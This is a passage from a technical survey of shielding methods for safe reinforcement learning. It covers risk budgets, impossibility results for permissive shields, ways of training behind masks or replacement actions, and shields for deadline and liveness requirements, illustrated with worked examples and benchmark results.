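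Könighofer and colleagues also consider permitting B only if the agent has not taken it before, which keeps the total at 0.1 on the chain. They prefer the threshold shield because rules that account for past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because such rules restrict the agent for a risk it has already survived. The second objection is reasonable if the aim is to avoid reckless actions. But if the requirement covers the whole run, ignoring the risks the agent has survived allows the total to rise from 0.1 to 0.34.

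### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem of accumulating risk by adding a number q to every state, which serves as a risk budget. The run starts with q = p, where p is the permitted probability of a violation. Whenever the agent acts, it also divides its budget among the possible next states, under two conditions:

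- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
- Each next state receives at least its own minimal risk. For an unsafe state, that is 1.

On the four-step chain with p = 0.1, taking B uses up the whole budget of 0.1 at once, because the bad state has probability 0.1 and must receive a budget of 1 (0.1 × 1 = 0.1). This leaves no budget for the other outcome, where the agent has to choose A for the rest of the run. If the agent chooses A first, it keeps the whole 0.1 for later.

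The budget can also grow. Suppose the car has a budget of 0.01 and accelerates with four free cells. It can assign a budget of 0 to the outcome without a slip and 0.1 to the outcome with a slip, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After a slip, the car has exactly the budget it needs to slow down at risk 0.1, so it doesn't need the separate fallback that a fixed threshold would require.

The first condition ensures that the average budget never rises above p as the run continues. Every run that has reached an unsafe state has a budget of 1 there, so if such runs had a total probability greater than p, the average budget would also exceed p. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most p, during training as well as later use.

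To apply the second condition, the shield needs the minimal risk of each state, or a slight overestimate of it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use sound methods, as TempestPy does, and require an upper bound that another round of the recursion never increases. This ensures that the agent always has at least one action within its risk budget. A tighter bound brings the best shielded policy closer to the best safe policy.

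The drawback is that the agent must decide how to divide its budget as well as propose an action, and it must learn in an enlarged environment whose states include a continuous number. An engineer therefore can't simply add this shield to an agent that has already been trained without a budget.

### Why no ordinary shield is both safe and fully permissive

An ordinary shield receives only the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, and either passes the choice on or replaces it. When the requirement allows no risk, such a shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always do both when the requirement allows some risk. For every risk limit ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state Markov decision process in which no shield has both properties.

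Take ν = 0.5. From the start, a fair coin flip sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room offers a harmless action, which leads to a harmless end state, and a fatal action, which leads to the bad state. The start, the two rooms and the two end states make five. Consider three policies:

- Policy X chooses the fatal action in room 1 and the harmless action in room 2. It fails with probability 0.5 and is therefore safe.
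- Policy Y chooses the harmless action in room 1 and the fatal action in room 2. It also fails with probability 0.5 and is safe.
- Policy Z chooses the fatal action in both rooms. It always fails.

Suppose the agent is in room 1 and proposes the fatal action. If the shield replaces it, the shield has changed policy X, which was safe. If the shield lets the action through, it has to replace the fatal action in room 2, since otherwise policy Z would pass unchanged. But then it also changes policy Y, which was safe. In both cases, the shield violates one of the two guarantees.

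The same argument works for other limits if we change the first step. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The start now leads to each room with probability x, straight to the bad state with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the harmless end state. A policy with one fatal room fails with probability exactly ν, and a policy with two fails with probability ν + x.

More memory would not help the shield. In room 1, the history is the same for policies X and Z, which differ only in what they would have done in room 2. The probability of failure depends on every branch a run could have taken, but a shield records only the branch taken. This isn't a problem when ν = 0, because a single fatal room then exceeds the permitted risk, so the shield can judge each branch separately.

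The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gets around the theorem because it receives more information. Before the coin flip, the agent must divide its budget of 0.5 between the rooms. An agent following policy X assigns 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which commits it to the harmless action in room 2. An agent following policy Y does the reverse, and no division permits policy Z.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

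If a shield has no information about the other branches, its designer has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the best case and one for the worst.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on every branch that the run did not take. At each step, it subtracts the smallest available risk from the risk of the agent's choice, multiplies the difference by the probability of the history so far, and adds the result to a running total of incurred risk. It multiplies by this probability because a risk on a branch that occurs half the time contributes only half as much to the overall risk. The shield allows any choice until one would push the total above ν minus the minimal risk at the start. From then on, it restricts such choices to the safest actions.

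On the four-step chain with ν = 0.1, the first B adds 0.1 to the total, which is just within the limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. In the two-room example, the optimistic shield fails. The fatal action in each room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which the limit allows. The shield therefore leaves policy Z unchanged, and Z always ends in the bad state.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible on all other branches. It adds up the incurred safety, which is how much the agent's choices have reduced the largest possible risk, weighted by the probability of the history. Once the total reaches the largest possible risk at the start minus the limit ν, even the worst behaviour elsewhere can't push the risk above ν, so the shield permits every action.

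On the chain, the largest possible risk is 0.3439, so the agent has to accumulate 0.2439 before the pessimistic shield permits B. Choosing the harmless action A three times contributes 0.0729, 0.081 and 0.09, which is exactly enough. The shield therefore permits B only at the last step, although taking B once at any step would be safe. In the two-room example, it blocks the fatal action in both rooms.

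Each of these shields keeps one of the two strong guarantees and weakens the other. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it ensures only that the choices made so far could belong to a safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may intervene whenever the choices so far could belong to an unsafe one. Heck and colleagues show that the relative shield of Jansen and colleagues lacks even the weak guarantees in some models. In one small example, the shield permits a choice that no safe policy could make, and in another it blocks a choice even though every policy in the model is safe.

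### Saturated shields and how to build them from logs

A shield can also permit the fatal action only in room 1. This shield is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. Permitting the fatal action only in room 2 gives another saturated shield. So does permitting it with probability up to 0.3 in room 1 and up to 0.7 in room 2, because the total risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

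A saturated shield exists for every Markov decision process and every limit. The general proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to find them. There are usually many saturated shields, and none permits everything that another permits. The best one depends on the agent's goal, so Heck and colleagues use records of the agent's behaviour to choose.

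Their offline method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of histories and proposed choices. For each entry, it does the following:

1. It adds the logged choice to the permitted ones, along with the earlier choices that led there.
2. It computes the highest probability of failure that any agent could now reach behind the shield. For this it works backwards from the longest histories, takes the worst permitted choice at each one, and assumes the safest behaviour wherever the log has no entry.
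3. If the result is at most ν, it keeps the addition. Otherwise it discards it.

Every shield along the way is safe, and the final shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield on all the logged entries. The order of the log matters because an early entry of little use can prevent a valuable later one from being allowed. In the two-room example, the shield allows whichever fatal action comes first in the log and blocks the other.

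The online method needs no log at the start. It shields one episode, meaning one run from the start state, and records every choice the agent proposed, including the blocked ones. After the episode, it adds these choices in the same way. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it in the next episode.

Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield immediately, so that an acceptable choice goes through the first time, can break the guarantee. Suppose the coin sends the agent to room 1, and the agent proposes the fatal action. The updated shield permits it, since a shield that permits the fatal action in only one room is safe. If the coin had sent the agent to room 2, the shield would have been updated to permit the fatal action there instead. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the agent takes the fatal action wherever the coin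 sends it, so it always fails. Updating only between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the coin flip.

The limit applies to each episode separately. With ν = 0.01, a training period of 10,000 episodes could still contain about 100 violations.

Both methods treat every history as a separate case. Heck and colleagues also built a memoryless version, which uses only the current state. It generalises faster from a small log, but it can't distinguish an agent that has already taken a risk from one that hasn't.

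### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models, which have between 15 and about 87,000 states. The corridor is a five-by-three grid. Two delivery tasks place a drone among obstacles and other drones, on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells. In the power-management model, a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out.

Each model had three agents. The greedy agent pursued only its reward, the timid agent was trained with a reward that favoured safe choices, and the random agent picked actions uniformly. With three limits for each model, this gives 36 combinations, and the table shows some of them. In each cell, the first number is the probability of a violation and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

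| Model, agent and limit | Absolute | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0.000, 2% | 0.000, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% | 0.000, 2% |
| Power management, greedy, 0.01 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% | 0.010, 79% | 0.009, 79% |
| Power management, random, 0.2 | 0.000, 80% | 0.131, 100% | 0.005, 83% | 0.006, 84% | 0.131, 100% |
| Small drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
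| Large drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.000, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0.000, 16% |

The additive shield failed most clearly in the power-management model. It allowed practically every choice the greedy agent made and left the probability of a violation at 0.479 for all three limits, the same as without a shield. At a limit of 0.01, the online shield reduced that probability to 0.010. With the additive shield, the probability of a violation exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations.

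Comparing 0.479 with 0.010 slightly overstates the online shield's benefit. Heck and colleagues calculated the first number exactly but estimated the second from simulated episodes of 50 steps, because a shield that keeps changing can't be analysed as a single model. In the same kind of simulation, the optimistic shield allowed practically all of this agent's choices, yet the probability of a violation was only about 0.165, seemingly because many failures come after step 50. The offline shield's value, also 0.010, was calculated exactly, so its improvement is real.

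The optimistic shield did badly in the corridor too, where the random agent committed violations with a probability of about 0.73 at every limit, even 0.05. The pessimistic shield kept to every limit but permitted almost exactly the same choices as the absolute shield. The original relative shield behaved like the absolute shield in all 36 combinations, as expected from the ratio rule when a risk-free policy exists.

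All four models have a policy that avoids the risk, so the experiments measure how much freedom an agent gains when its designer accepts some risk. They don't cover worlds where the risk is unavoidable, and they assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right.

The gain in freedom varies a lot. On the small drone grid, the online shield with a limit of 0.01 raised the share of permitted choices from 55% to 81% for the timid agent, but only from 20.7% to 21.4% for the greedy agent. For the random agent on that grid, the online and offline shields did not increase the share at any limit, probably because an agent that acts at random rarely repeats a history. The memoryless shield did better, permitting 81% of the choices at a limit of 0.2, compared with 72%. It also permitted every choice in the third row of the table, where the agent was already within the limit.

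In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps, but the greedy agent on the small drone grid needed more steps.

The extra safety makes the offline and online shields somewhat slower than the absolute shield and increases their memory use. On one processor core, the absolute shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, including simulation time, compared with 1,600 to 2,300 for the offline shield and 700 to 1,800 for the online shield. Both are slower partly because they must solve a small optimisation problem to check whether a randomised choice is a mixture of permitted ones. The absolute shield needed at most 11 megabytes of additional memory, while the offline shield needed 40 to 391 and the online shield 72 to 432.

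A larger model did not always need more memory. The online shield used over four times as much for the small drone grid as for the large one. Speed depends more on episode length, since longer episodes produce longer histories. On the small drone grid, the online shield processed 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes.

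## How does a learning algorithm train behind a shield?

A learning algorithm trains behind a shield much as it does without one, except that the shield stops some of the agent's choices from reaching the environment. With a pre-shield, the algorithm only has to work with a shorter list of actions. When a post-shield replaces the agent's action, the engineer has to decide which of the two actions the algorithm learns from. This choice doesn't change the safety guarantee, but it affects how well the agent learns and how it would behave without the shield.

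### One step with each kind of shield

When the car is at speed 1 with four free cells ahead, the absolute shield permits speeds 0 and 1 and blocks speed 2. In this state, the agent's current policy might pick speeds 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

With a pre-shield, one training step goes as follows:

1. The shield looks up the state and gives the agent the list of permitted speeds, 0 and 1.
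2. The agent draws a speed from this list, say speed 1.
3. The environment moves the car and returns a reward.
4. The algorithm updates the policy using the old state, speed 1, the reward and the new state.

With a post-shield, the agent draws from all three speeds, and half the time it draws speed 2. The shield then replaces speed 2 with a permitted speed, say speed 1, and the car moves at that speed. The reward reflects that move, so the algorithm has one reward but two actions, the chosen one and the executed one.

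### Masking inside the algorithm

A policy-gradient method, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a neural network that gives every action a score. It converts the scores into probabilities, then adjusts the network so that actions with better results become more likely. Masking sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and rescales the rest:

```
π_m(a|s) = π(a|s) / (sum of π(b|s) over all permitted b)   if a is permitted
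π_m(a|s) = 0                                               otherwise
```

The car's probabilities become 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for speed 0 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for speed 1. The update must also use π_m instead of π, because the action came from π_m. As a result, training doesn't directly correct an action's score in states where the shield blocks it. The score can change there only as a side effect of training on other states.

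Q-learning instead estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the expected return if the agent takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how masking changes a deep Q-network, which computes these values with a neural network. When the agent explores, it draws at random from the permitted actions only. When it exploits what it has learned, it takes the permitted action with the highest value. The update also changes, moving Q(s, a) towards

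r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all a′ permitted in s′).

Leaving the mask out of this last formula would cause errors. Suppose the best permitted action in s′ has a value of 3, while a blocked action still has its initial estimate of 10. An unmasked update would use the 10, even though the agent can never take that action, and the error would spread to earlier states.

Masking is harder when actions are continuous, because the shield can't list them all. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the agent's choice to fit the safe range. If steering angles range from −30 to 30 degrees and only −10 to 10 are safe, the shield divides every choice by three, so 24 degrees becomes 8. Their formula requires the permitted range to have the same centre as the full range, so if everything from −10 to 30 degrees were safe, the agent could still use only −10 to 10.

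### Replacing a rejected action

A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement. In TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer leave this rule to the user and suggest three options:

- **A fixed safe action**, such as braking, is the simplest, but it has to be safe wherever the shield uses it. "Choose speed 0" would not work for the car, which can't stop at once from speed 2.
- **The least risky action** keeps the agent as far from danger as possible, though it may also keep it from its goal. The shield has already computed the risks, so this option needs no further model.
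- **The safe action with the highest estimated value** disrupts the learned policy least. Early in training, however, the estimates may be poor.

Another option, called projection, is to execute the permitted action nearest to the one the agent chose. This works for steering angles and motor forces, where distance has a clear meaning, but not for a choice between landing, waiting and dropping a parcel.

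The shield can also pick a permitted action at random, or the agent can give it a ranked list of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues propose the second option, in which the shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks a safe action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe.

The rule affects which actions the agent gets to practise. For the car with four free cells, the executed speeds have these probabilities:

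| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Post-shield, always speed 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Post-shield, random permitted speed | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Post-shield, nearest permitted speed | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Projection replaces every rejected action with one at the edge of the permitted range, so the agent explores the edge more than the interior, as Krasowski and colleagues point out. Always substituting the same safe action concentrates practice on that action. Random replacement spreads the extra practice evenly, which helps exploration but makes it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned.

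### Which action gets the credit

After a replacement, the algorithm can learn from the step in four ways, which Krasowski and colleagues compare:

- It credits the reward to the chosen action.
- It credits the reward to the executed action.
- It credits the reward to the chosen action but subtracts a penalty for the intervention.
- It makes two updates, one for the executed action with the real reward and one for the chosen action with the penalty.

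With a ranked list, the algorithm can make even more updates. If Alshiekh and colleagues' agent lists three actions and all are unsafe, it can learn about four actions from a single step, the three it listed and the safe one the shield chose instead.

When the algorithm credits the chosen action, the agent learns what its choices lead to behind the shield. If the shield always replaces speed 2 with speed 1 in this state, the agent learns that the two choices have the same value. The estimate for speed 2 is correct while the shield stays on, but wrong if the shield is removed.

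Crediting the executed action teaches the agent about the real environment, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend it for post-shields. It suits Q-learning, which is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that some other rule selected. PPO is on-policy and assumes that its current policy selected the actions, so its update is biased when another rule selected them.

Crediting the executed action can bias training, as the car example shows. Suppose every speed earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the algorithm credits the chosen speed, the updates cancel out on average. If it credits the executed speed and the shield uses the nearest permitted one, speed 1 appears in 80% of the updates, although the policy gives it a probability of only 30%. For a basic policy-gradient method, the average change in an action's score is proportional to the reward times the difference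 between these two shares. The score of speed 1 therefore changes in proportion to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and that of speed 2 in proportion to 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. This makes the blocked speed less likely, but if every speed earns −1 instead, the signs flip and training makes it more likely. Practical algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return, which removes the bias in this example but not in general.

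Projection also causes a problem called action aliasing, in which many different choices become the same executed action. If the steering limit is 10 degrees, choices of 15 and 40 degrees both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that 15 was closer to a safe choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and Krasowski, 2025) compares two ways to integrate projection. One treats the projection as part of the environment. The other builds it into the policy as a differentiable layer, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the choice affects the executed action. Beyond the limit, a small change in the chosen steering angle has no effect on the executed action, so the calculated gradient is zero. Aliasing therefore harms the second method more, although a suitable penalty can make it as good as the first or better.

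### What a penalty for interventions does

Penalising blocked actions gives the agent a reason to avoid them. Without a penalty, speeds 1 and 2 have the same value in the example above, so the agent may keep choosing speed 2. A penalty of c lowers the value of speed 2 by c, so the agent learns to choose speed 1 itself. For projection, the penalty can grow with the distance between the chosen and the executed action, so 40 degrees is penalised more than 15.

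In principle, the penalty doesn't change the best behaviour behind the shield. A policy that relies on replacements could choose the replacement actions itself, and the car would move the same way without a penalty. During training, however, a neural network may generalise the penalty too broadly. After many penalties for choosing speed 2 with four free cells, it may also undervalue speed 2 with five free cells, where the shield permits it. The agent would then be more cautious than the shield requires.

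The evidence on penalties is mixed. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the agent that listed three actions and received no penalty found the best path, while agents that received a penalty or proposed a single action settled on worse ones. The agents stored their values in a table, so a network's overgeneralisation can't explain the result. The experiment covered only 100 episodes, however, so the other agents may have needed more time. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, penalties gave the best results.

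### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any finite Markov decision process if they try every action often enough and reduce their step size at a suitable rate. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a fixed shield preserves such guarantees, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process.

For a pre-shield, the new process is the old one without the blocked actions. For a post-shield, let ρ(b|s, a) be the probability that the shield executes b after rejecting a in state s. The new transition probabilities are:

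```
P′(s, a, s′) = P(s, a, s′)                         if a is permitted in s
P′(s, a, s′) = sum over all permitted b of
               ρ(b|s, a) · P(s, b, s′)             otherwise
```

The rewards change in the same way. The result has states, actions and fixed probabilities, so the original proof still applies, and the algorithm converges to the best policy available behind the shield. Since an absolute shield never blocks a safe policy, this is also the best safe policy under the model.

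The probabilities P in this formula come from the real environment, not the safety model. Learning can therefore converge even if the safety model is wrong. But the resulting policy is then only the best one that a faulty shield allows, and that shield may permit crashes or block a better route.

The argument requires ρ to stay constant, which rules out a shield that replaces actions with the one of highest estimated value, because the estimates change during training. A ranked list avoids the problem, since the ranking is part of the agent's choice and the shield always treats a given list the same way. Q-learning can also avoid it by crediting the executed action and masking its updates. It then learns about the permitted actions directly, however the shield picks among them.

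The argument also fails while the shield is changing. Jansen and colleagues adjust their threshold when the agent gets stuck, and Heck and colleagues update their online shield after every episode. These adjustments can be useful, but the agent is then learning in an environment whose rules keep changing. If the shield stops changing, the argument applies from then on.

A subtler failure occurs when the shield uses information that the agent can't observe. Suppose the agent controlling the hot-water tank sees only the water level and chooses to close the valve at 50 litres. The valve closes if it has been open for three seconds, but the shield keeps it open if only one second has passed. The outcome depends on a timer that the agent can't see, so from the agent's point of view, the environment is no longer a Markov decision process. A penalty makes this worse, because the agent is punished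 for closing the valve at 50 litres even though this is often allowed.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the agent to observe the shield's internal state as well, which here includes the valve timer. This isn't necessary if the environment's current state determines the shield's response, as it does for the car. The risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues meets the requirement by including the remaining budget in the state. With the history-based shields of Heck and colleagues, the agent would need a summary of the run so far.

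Even when all these conditions hold, the argument shows only that the algorithm keeps the guarantees it had without a shield. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually have none, so their performance behind a shield has to be measured.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two simulated control tasks. In the first, the agent balances an inverted pendulum, a one-metre rod with a mass of one kilogram. In the second, it keeps a drone hovering at a set point while random disturbances push the drone horizontally and vertically. The drone moves in a vertical plane, and its state consists of its position and velocity (two numbers each), tilt and rotation speed.

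The experiments used five algorithms: PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, deep Q-learning, and two off-policy methods for continuous actions, TD3 and soft actor-critic. Each algorithm trained ten times in every configuration, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. All three shielding methods used the same set of safe states, the continuous counterpart of a winning region, so differences in performance between them came from how each changed the agent's actions.

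None of the shielded agents violated the safety requirement during training, while the unshielded ones still violated it even after their performance had levelled off. The disturbances came from the same bounded set that the safety calculation assumed, so these results confirm that the shields work when the model is right but don't test them when it is wrong.

On the drone task, replacement with a random permitted action earned a higher average reward than projection or masking when the algorithms credited the chosen action without a penalty. Replacement also needed fewer interventions than projection. Its interventions are harder to compare with those of masking, because Krasowski and colleagues counted altered actions for replacement and projection but measured the size of the permitted action set for masking.

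The choice of which action to credit mattered as well:

| Update | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | Good | Much worse than with replacement |
| Chosen action with penalty | Highest reward, fewest interventions | Highest reward, fewest interventions |
| Executed action | Worse than crediting the chosen action | Better than crediting the chosen action |
| Both updates | Worse than crediting the chosen action | Better than crediting the chosen action |

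With a penalty, both methods earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action clearly harmed PPO, as expected for an on-policy method. The table averages over all five algorithms, two of them versions of PPO, so it doesn't refute Könighofer and colleagues' advice for off-policy methods.

Masking may have done worse partly because of how Krasowski and colleagues implemented it. Three of the five algorithms used continuous actions, for which the rescaling formula can exclude many safe choices, whereas a discrete mask keeps every action the shield has verified as safe. In a driving study they review, masking converged slightly faster than projection.

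A study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), also covered in the review, found that a fixed backup controller performed better than random safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues likewise report that a backup controller with a penalty was among their best methods and simple to implement. That makes it a sensible first choice for continuous control, though results from two small tasks don't show whether it would work as well in other applications.

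### Weighting actions by their probability of safety

All the methods so far either permit an action or reject it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead make each action less likely in proportion to its risk. Their safety model is a probabilistic logic program, a set of logical rules combined with uncertain facts such as "there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8". From these, the program calculates the probability P(safe|s, a) that action a is safe in state s. The shielded policy is

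π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a) / P(safe|s),

where P(safe|s) is the sum of π(b|s) · P(safe|s, b) over all actions b. If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, this is the same as masking.

Suppose the car is at speed 1 with three free cells, and its policy again chooses speeds 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a slip probability of 0.1, speeds 0 and 1 carry no risk and speed 2 has a risk of 0.19, so speed 2 is safe with probability 0.81. Multiplying each speed's policy probability by its probability of safety gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.405, which add up to 0.905. Dividing by this sum gives new probabilities of about 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45.

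Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so the algorithm can work out how a small change in the network affects π⁺ and train the shielded policy directly. It uses π⁺ both to choose the executed action and to compute the update, which avoids a mismatch between chosen and executed actions. Risky actions keep some probability, so the algorithm can still learn about them, unlike with a hard mask. Yang and colleagues add a second term to the training objective that favours policies with a high probability of safety.

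According to the model, reweighting never makes the policy less safe in the current state. If an action drawn from the original policy has probability p of being safe, the average safety is E[p] before reweighting and E[p²]/E[p] afterwards. The second value is at least as high because E[p²] ≥ E[p]².

However, the reduction in risk can be small. In the example, the risk falls only from 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 to about 0.085, whereas a threshold shield with a limit of 0.05 would block speed 2 entirely. The reduction is even smaller if the logic program underestimates the risk. Probabilistic logic shields are useful for training with uncertain sensors, but the formula alone doesn't keep risk below a chosen limit.

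### What happens when the shield is removed

Alshiekh and colleagues argue for keeping a post-shield on after training, based on how the updates work rather than on an experiment in which they removed it. The same reasoning applies to pre-shields, and how an agent is likely to behave without its shield depends on the training method.

In masked Q-learning, the agent never tries blocked actions, so their values may never change. Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 and all values start at 0. Every permitted action that the agent has learned about then has a negative value, while the blocked actions still have a value of 0. If the mask is then removed, the agent prefers the actions that the shield used to block. Masked policy-gradient methods have a similar problem, because training doesn't directly lower the scores of blocked actions.

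With a post-shield, penalising interventions reduces the danger, and the low intervention rates in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues suggest that agents learn to avoid most blocked actions. But an agent with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing a blocked action at each step will still propose at least one in about 18% of 200-step episodes.

Könighofer and colleagues note that engineers can simplify the reward function when the shield already enforces some of the requirements. The simplified reward may give the agent no reason to avoid accidents, which would leave it without any protection against them if the shield were removed.

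To remove the shield safely, an engineer would have to verify the trained policy itself. For the car, this means checking that the policy chooses a permitted speed in every state it can reach. The check would depend on the same safety model as the shield, and would have to be repeated after any further training.

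## Can a shield enforce more than the avoidance of bad states?

A shield can enforce any requirement with a deadline, because a missed deadline can be detected after finitely many steps. Without a deadline, a shield that only blocks actions can keep a goal reachable, but it can't make the agent pursue it. Either way, the guarantee covers only the requirement as written.

The absolute shield for the car on the short road always permits a parked car to stay at speed 0, so a car that never moves satisfies "never crash" forever. Suppose the designer also requires the car to eventually drive up to the obstacle to unload. This is a liveness property, so the shield has no definite moment at which to block speed 0, because the car might leave by itself at the next step however long it has stood still.

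### Keeping the goal within reach

A shield can block every action after which the goal becomes impossible. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that should not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. The shield's winning region is then the set of states from which the drone can still guarantee its arrival.

This ensures arrival only if the agent meets an extra condition. Könighofer and colleagues mention an ε-greedy agent, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows. Suppose the agent can force its arrival within n steps from every state in the winning region, and always takes each permitted action with probability at least δ. It then makes all the right choices in any n steps with probability at least δⁿ. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after k runs of n steps is at most (1 − δⁿ)ᵏ, which tends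 to zero as k grows.

The wait can be very long. With δ = 0.1 and n = 10, the bound guarantees only a one-in-ten-billion chance of success per stretch. Engineers also tend to switch exploration off after training, and a drone that has learned to prefer its charging station may then stay there forever.

Without a charger, the battery sets a deadline. Suppose the drone has 20 units of charge, uses one per step even when hovering, and is eight steps from its destination. The shield lets it hover for 12 steps and then permits only moves that bring it closer. But if the drone can land and switch off its motors, it can again wait forever.

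### Deadlines

"Every request must be answered within five time units" is a safety property, and an automaton can track it by counting steps. Suppose the car starts at speed 0 with five free cells ahead and must have at most one free cell ahead within six steps. The automaton needs eight states: six for the number of steps left, one for "arrived" and one for "too late", which is unsafe. The synthesis procedure combines this automaton with the car model and solves the safety game as before.

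The worst case for the deadline is a car that never slips, because it covers the least ground and needs four steps at speed 1. The shield therefore lets the car stand still for two steps and blocks speed 0 when four steps remain. With a deadline of three steps, no shield exists.

A deadline also changes what counts as a conservative model. If the real car sometimes stalls and travels less far than the model allows, the shield against crashes is still correct, but the deadline shield can fail.

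Counting also enlarges the model. At one step per second, a 30-minute deadline needs 1,800 counting states, which turns a 36-cell grid into a model with about 64,800 states. The designer has to choose a deadline long enough for a shield to exist but short enough that the agent can't idle for most of the time.

### Making progress more likely

Some goals have no natural deadline, such as returning to a charging station again and again. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that enforces such goals by changing the probabilities of actions. The shield needs a correct graph of the possible transitions, though not their probabilities, and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

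From this graph, an algorithm works out which actions are unsafe, which ones the agent may take only finitely often, and which ones count as progress. The shield gives unsafe actions probability zero and makes the second group less likely each time the agent takes one of them. It also counts how many times the agent has passed up a progress action since it last took one. It adds γ times this count to the probabilities of the progress actions, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Finally, it removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

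Suppose a parked car chooses speed 0 with probability 0.8 and speed 1, the progress action, with probability 0.2. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, the probability of speed 1 rises to (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 after ten steps of waiting. After 70 steps, the probability of speed 0 has fallen to 0.8/8 = 0.1, so the shield removes speed 0 and the car has to drive.

Unlike an absolute safety shield, this one also alters policies that would have made progress without it. Anand and colleagues prove that small values of γ and θ keep the discounted return as close as desired to that of the original policy, provided the goal is attainable from every state. However, a small γ means a longer wait. An engineer can change γ while the robot is running, for instance by raising it when the battery is low.

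### Assumptions in exchange for guarantees

Often the agent can reach a goal only if the environment cooperates. GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of linear temporal logic for such conditional requirements. A GR(1) specification says that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system satisfies certain guarantees:

```
(θe and G ρe and GF Je1 and GF Je2 ...)
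      implies
(θs and G ρs and GF Js1 and GF Js2 ...)
```

The letters e and s stand for the environment and the system. On each side, θ describes the initial state, G ρ is a rule that must hold at every step, and each GF J is a goal that must be met infinitely often. Synthesis takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for full linear temporal logic.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such specifications. One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding:

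- **Guarantee 1:** after high water, the pump runs in the next step.
- **Guarantee 2:** after methane, the pump is off in the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- **Assumption 1:** after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- **Assumption 2:** high water and methane never occur together.

When there is neither high water nor methane, the shield lets the agent choose whether to pump, so the agent can learn to pump when electricity is cheap. Like the drone's battery shield, this shield keeps GF goals achievable but does not enforce them.

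Georgescu and colleagues also tried adding the goal that high water always clears eventually. This made the specification unrealisable (no strategy can satisfy it), because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane occur again and again. A monitor can't refute this assumption from a finite record, so it can only warn that no such gap has occurred for a long time.

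A synthesis tool can thus expose a missing assumption but not a missing guarantee, because omitting a guarantee only makes the specification easier to satisfy. If the engineer had forgotten guarantee 2, synthesis would have succeeded, and the shield would have let the agent run the pump when methane was present.

### Repairing a specification at run time

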